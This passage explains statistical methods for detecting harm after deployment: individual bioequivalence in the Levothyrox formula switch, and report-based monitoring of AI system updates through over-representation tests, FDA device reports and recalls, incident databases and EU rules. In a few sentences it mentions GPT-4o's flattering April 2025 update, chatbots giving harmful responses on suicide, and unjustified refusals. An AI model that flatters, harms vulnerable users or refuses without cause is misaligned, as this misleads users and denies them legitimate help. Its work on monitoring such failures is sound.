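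The variation in the individual ratios, measured on a logarithmic scale, has three parts:

variance of the ratios = variance from lasting personal differences between the formulas + occasion-to-occasion variance with the old formula + occasion-to-occasion variance with the new formula

Statisticians call the first part the *subject-by-formulation interaction*, and it matters most for safety. Levothyroxine stays in the body for days, so random variation in absorption largely averages out in patients who take it daily, but someone who always absorbs more from the new tablets will gradually accumulate too much. The single-dose trial measured only the sum of the three parts. A trial that gives each person each formula at least twice can estimate the last two parts and subtract them from the sum, much as repeated runs of both versions of an AI system separate real change from noise.

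The interaction could be zero or large enough to matter. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used a standard deviation of 0.15 as its cut-off for an important interaction. At that level, lasting differences would put 13.7% of people outside even the wider range of 0.8 to 1.25. But these differences would account for only about a fifth of the variance that the Levothyrox trial's confidence interval implies, so an interaction of that size could easily be hidden in the data.

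A larger trial of the same kind doesn't help either. More volunteers make the estimate of the average more precise, but they don't reduce the differences between people. The new formula passed with 204 volunteers, which is strong evidence about the average but adds nothing about any one person. With the same variation but only 24 volunteers, the interval would have run from roughly 88% to 112% and the formula would have failed.

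Concordet and colleagues acknowledge that the trial wasn't designed to test *individual equivalence*, which requires that each person respond similarly to both formulas. They call their result a warning signal, not proof that switching is unsafe. Responding to two of several letters about the article, Concordet, Gandia and colleagues say in *Authors’ Reply to Coste et al* (2019) that they never tried to explain the reported symptoms and meant only to challenge the use of average equivalence as evidence that patients can switch. In *Authors’ Reply to Castello-Bridoux et al* (2019), they argue that a company that imposes a new formula of such a sensitive drug on millions of people has a duty to measure and report both the interaction and the variation within each person.

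Regulators considered individual equivalence for years but never adopted it as a general requirement. Its trials are more complicated and expensive, and experts disagree about how to define and analyse it. Average equivalence may be enough for most medicines. The case for requiring individual equivalence is strongest when small differences in dose matter and patients can't keep the old product.

### Starting a product and switching to it

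Average equivalence is more useful for a patient starting treatment than for one switching formulas. A doctor adjusts a new patient's dose to whichever formula the patient takes, which corrects for a personal tendency to absorb more or less of it. A patient who switches has a dose that fits the old formula, so they need to know how the new one compares for them, and a trial average can't show this.

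Current recommendations advise against unnecessary changes of levothyroxine brand and call for a TSH blood test six weeks after a necessary one, according to Jansen and colleagues. One result out of range doesn't prove that the switch was responsible, since about a fifth of the Dutch patients who stayed on their old brand also had one. But the doctor can repeat the test and adjust the dose whatever the cause.

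The European Thyroid Association and the Thyroid Federation International issued joint advice on switching formulas in 2018. Chmelařová and colleagues report that other European countries that later changed formula and followed this advice did not have a crisis like the French one. This doesn't settle what happened in France, because the advice could have helped either by catching real imbalances through monitoring or by reducing alarm through clear information.

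## What reports about AI systems can show

In 2021, Embi proposed monitoring medical algorithms for harm the way regulators monitor medicines, and called this *algorithmovigilance*. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) describes how patients, nurses, hospitals and developers could all report suspected harms using a shared vocabulary. Each system would come with a table of its known failures, showing how often each occurs and which patients it affects.

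Reports from people can catch failures that no automated monitor looks for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Most medicines keep the same formula for years, but a developer can change an AI system every week, which leaves little time to collect reports about any one version. A drug report can identify the product by its name and batch number, but Balendran and colleagues want AI reports to include the version, the hardware, the software that prepared the data and the events that led to the error.

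Reports with the wrong version listed make the versions look more alike. Suppose 10% of reports about an old version and 50% of those about a new one concern invented sources, and both versions receive the same number of reports. If one report in five lists the wrong version, the shares appear as 18% and 42%, and the proportional reporting ratio falls from 5 to 2.3. If no version is listed, the operator can only use the date to infer it, which is unreliable during a staged release because both versions are running at the same time.

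To find out whether a drug caused a reaction, doctors sometimes stop it and then give it again. Balendran and colleagues suggest reproducing the error as the equivalent for AI. Software has an advantage over medicines here, because an operator who has kept the old version and the original input can run both versions on that input several times and make a paired comparison. This shows whether the failure is new, but not how common it is or whether the update did more good than harm. People complaining about a new version report what it gets wrong, so the reruns will find negative flips but no positive ones.

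### Testing whether a group is over-represented

An operator often knows roughly who uses a system, even without a count of all failures. Dai and colleagues use this to look for groups that suffer more harm than others. For each group, they test whether its share of reports is more than β times its share of users, where β is a chosen factor. If a group makes up 10% of users and β is 1.75, they look for evidence that it accounts for more than 17.5% of reports. One version bets on each new report, as described earlier, and applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups.

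A high share of reports can mean more harm or more complaining:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative harm × relative reporting

Relative harm is a group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the same figure for all users. If relative reporting is at most 1.25 for every group, a group whose share of reports is 1.75 times its share of users must have at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average rate of harm.

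The 25% is an assumption that the reports can't confirm. The test also can't flag very large groups, because the average includes the group itself. If a group with 60% of users filed every report, its reporting rate would still be only 1.67 times the average.

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on VAERS, the US system for reporting suspected side effects of vaccines. They processed reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination in order of arrival, testing 29 overlapping groups defined by age, sex or both. With β set to 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With β set to 3, it flagged the same groups after 80 and 302 reports, respectively. Later studies confirmed that the risk was highest in young men.

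This is fast, but the researchers already knew which side effect to examine. In 2021, doctors' descriptions of individual cases were needed to identify myocarditis first. The speed of detection also depended on the order of the reports. When Dai and colleagues shuffled them 100 times, the betting test flagged a group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles.

Dai and colleagues' second trial used 2019 data on US mortgage applications to three large lenders. They defined the harm as a refusal despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. They had no actual complaints, so they simulated three patterns of reporting. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orders.

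| Who reports a refusal | Reports until first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative harm of flagged group | Reports until first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative harm of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone who was refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

Even in the last row, where people who hadn't suffered the harm were the most likely to report, the flagged groups had suffered well above the average, although the formula didn't guarantee this. Under that pattern, one group filed 2.7 times as many reports per harm as the average, so a share of reports 1.2 times the expected one guarantees only a relative harm of at least 1.2 ÷ 2.7, or 0.44. A faster but less strict version of the test did worse. With β set to 1.6 and the same pattern of reporting, the groups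 it flagged first had an average relative harm of just 1.05.

### Comparing reports before and after an update

Dai and colleagues' method follows a single system over time, but similar arithmetic works for an update. In the opening example, group A makes 9,000 requests and group B makes 1,000 under each version. Suppose people in group A report 10% of the failures they experience and people in group B report 20%.

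| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, group A | 450 | 360 |
| Failures, group B | 50 | 140 |
| Reports, group A | 45 | 36 |
| Reports, group B | 10 | 28 |

Under the old version, both groups have a failure rate of 5%. But group B makes 10% of the requests and files 18% of the reports, so it is over-represented by a factor of 1.8. Given enough reports, an analyst who assumed that no group over-reports by more than 25% would wrongly conclude that group B suffers more harm.

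Comparing the two versions avoids this mistake. The ratio of group B's reports to group A's is 0.22 for the old version and 0.78 for the new one, a 3.5-fold increase. This exactly matches the change in failure rates, since group B's rate went from the same as group A's to 3.5 times as high (14% against 4%). Group B's greater readiness to complain cancels out because it is the same under both versions. Even with this few reports, the chi-square statistic is 8.9, well above the 5% threshold of 3.8 for a single group chosen in advance. If the groups' shares of use have also changed, the operator divides each version's ratio of reports by its ratio of requests.

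The calculation goes wrong if the update changes who complains. News coverage can distort this comparison as it does a proportional reporting ratio. If people in group B start to report 60% of their failures instead of 20%, the ratio triples even if the system hasn't changed. The ratio can just as easily understate a real change. If group B's failures rise to 140 but become harder to notice, and people report only 7% of them, group B files about 10 reports. The ratio then rises by only about a quarter, when it should rise by a factor of 3.5.

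An operator can allow for some change in reporting. If group B's readiness to complain, relative to group A's, could have doubled at most, then a 3.5-fold increase in its relative complaints still implies that its relative harm rose by a factor of at least 1.75. The operator can choose that limit by looking at complaints the update can't have affected, such as those about billing. If group B's share of those rose too, its members have probably become readier to complain in general. Grading a random sample of each group's conversations is a stronger check, since it doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

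A test that runs continuously should also restart at each update. Suppose it has collected 1,000 reports on the old version, 10% of them from group B, when an update raises group B's share of new reports to 28%. It would take another 714 reports for group B's share of the total to reach 17.5%, and more than that for the test to raise an alarm.

Restarting requires knowing when the update happened. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that a company knows when it released each update, while an outside body that collects reports knows little beyond what they contain. The researchers know of no public system in mainstream use that collects individual reports about a particular AI system and analyses them together.

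Social media posts sometimes reveal failures after an update. Complaints on Twitter helped OpenAI notice the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But that failure affected nearly everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots, so posts about it spread. A failure that affects few people and is dull to read about is much less likely to attract attention. It is also hard to tell which version a post describes. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT, but many of these cases had begun weeks earlier, so the April update can't have been the only cause.

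### Reports and recalls of medical AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already collects reports about AI products used in medicine. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023.

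A laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor (275) accounted for 63% of the reports. In Babic and colleagues' breakdown, the four product categories with the most reports contain only 82% of them, so their statement that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports cannot be correct.

A large number of reports doesn't show that a device is dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used it and the manufacturer may be diligent about reporting. Some of the glucose monitor's reported malfunctions were user errors, such as using expired test strips. A remote patient monitoring system had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the staff who needed them.

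The reports also lack much of the information needed to compare versions. The date of the event is missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the location is missing from all of them. The main classification has only three categories: malfunction, injury and death. 91% of the reports fall under malfunction, which doesn't distinguish a missed disease from a false alarm. In both reports classified as deaths, the person reporting the death had not attributed it to the device.

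Some failures can't appear in a report about one patient. Poor calibration, for example, shows only across many patients, since a healthy patient to whom a device gave an 80% chance of disease may be one of the 20% expected not to have it. Babic and colleagues note that, for the same reason, the reports can't show whether error rates differ by age, sex or race.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what predicts recalls, which are a more serious outcome than reports. Of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 43 (4.8%) had a recall, half of them within about 15 months. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one.

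Much of that gap may come from other differences between the devices. For example, products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimate that a typical radiology device has a 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year if it had no clinical study and a 3.7% chance if it had one. The uncertainty is large enough that the true difference could be zero.

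They also found more recalls among devices that had appeared in European safety notices. Manufacturers issue these notices to announce corrective action, so this link is partly circular. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching entry in either the US reports or the European notices, so an operator relying on these sources would have had no warning in about half of the cases.

Neither study could detect a shift between versions, because both treat a device as a single unit, however many versions its manufacturer has released. Ren and colleagues measure time from the device's authorisation, so a recall after 15 months might concern the original software or an update released the week before. The small number of reports would be a problem even if the version were recorded in each one. Outside the two products with the most reports, Babic and colleagues had 349 reports for more than 800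 devices over 14 years.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months if they have significantly updated a device's training data or changed the conditions in which it is used. Analysts would then at least know which reports came before a change and which came after.

### Public databases of AI incidents

Outside medicine, the main public records are collections of news stories, such as the AI Incident Database. The number of incidents in such a database depends on how often AI systems cause harm, how much people use them and how much attention journalists give them.

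Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, checked the database against better records for driverless cars. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days, along with the total distance driven. From 2019 to early 2025, the monthly numbers of incidents in the two sources had a correlation of only 0.12. Abraham and colleagues also used each source to sort the months into phases such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

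Incidents took an average of 170 days to enter the database. A car's software can change several times in that period, so sorting incidents by report date would often attribute them to the wrong version.

The California records also make it possible to calculate incidents per million miles. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the rate appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving explains the number of incidents, rather than worsening safety. The data are consistent with that, but the decline in the rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274).

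Adjusting for press attention is harder. For incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), Abraham and colleagues measured public attention by Google searches for "deepfake" and measured use by the popularity of deepfake software among programmers. After adjusting for both, the risk appears to have jumped in March 2022, about a year before the number of incidents surged. But people also search for deepfakes more when deepfakes do more harm, so adjusting for attention may remove part of a real increase.

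*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates the amount of harm from *exposure*, the number of opportunities for harm. One of its cases is chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from two for 2024 to 12 for 2025, but only six of those 12 described what had happened to a particular person. The others were safety tests or general warnings.

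For better estimates, Mengesha and colleagues combined surveys, web traffic and figures published by OpenAI.

| US chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All such conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful or inadequate response | 60% | 33% |

Harm rose by about two thirds, but exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell. These estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% probability that harm per conversation fell while exposure grew, a 10% probability that harm per conversation rose, and a 32% probability that the data are inconclusive.

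The fall from 60% to 33% is in effect a comparison of versions, based on OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-5 on difficult conversations, not on reports of harm. Mengesha and colleagues applied those results to all conversations on the subject and to other companies' chatbots. If ordinary conversations are easier to handle than the test cases, the true number of harmful responses is lower in both years, and the improvement could be larger or smaller than estimated.

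### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release and to report serious incidents to national authorities. Sidhu and colleagues list what counts as serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other cases.

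The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the starting date for most rules on high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, which would in practice also delay the monitoring and reporting duties. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including tracking and reporting serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

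None of these rules requires results broken down by failure type, group and version. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither the Act's article on monitoring nor the code of practice for general-purpose models specifies how to analyse the data. The Commission's reporting template includes the software version, as Sidhu and colleagues note. That would help an investigator link an incident to an update. But the template's question about what went wrong is open-ended, so providers may describe the same failure differently. The authorities also have no duty to combine or publish the reports. A shift among less serious failures, such as a rise in unjustified refusals for one group of users, would be reportable only if it led to one of the listed harms.

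US state laws are narrower. California's frontier AI law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few developers of the most advanced models and only the most serious incidents.

Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes which updates it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. It can then release updates that follow the plan without new FDA authorisation. The law lets the FDA require performance standards for these updates and notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. The law doesn't require manufacturers to report each version's failures by type and patient group.

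A manufacturer could still write such a comparison into its plan by setting a limit on how far each type of failure may rise in each group, then testing both versions against those limits before releasing the update. This would catch some shifts before they reached patients, whereas reports can only reveal them afterwards.
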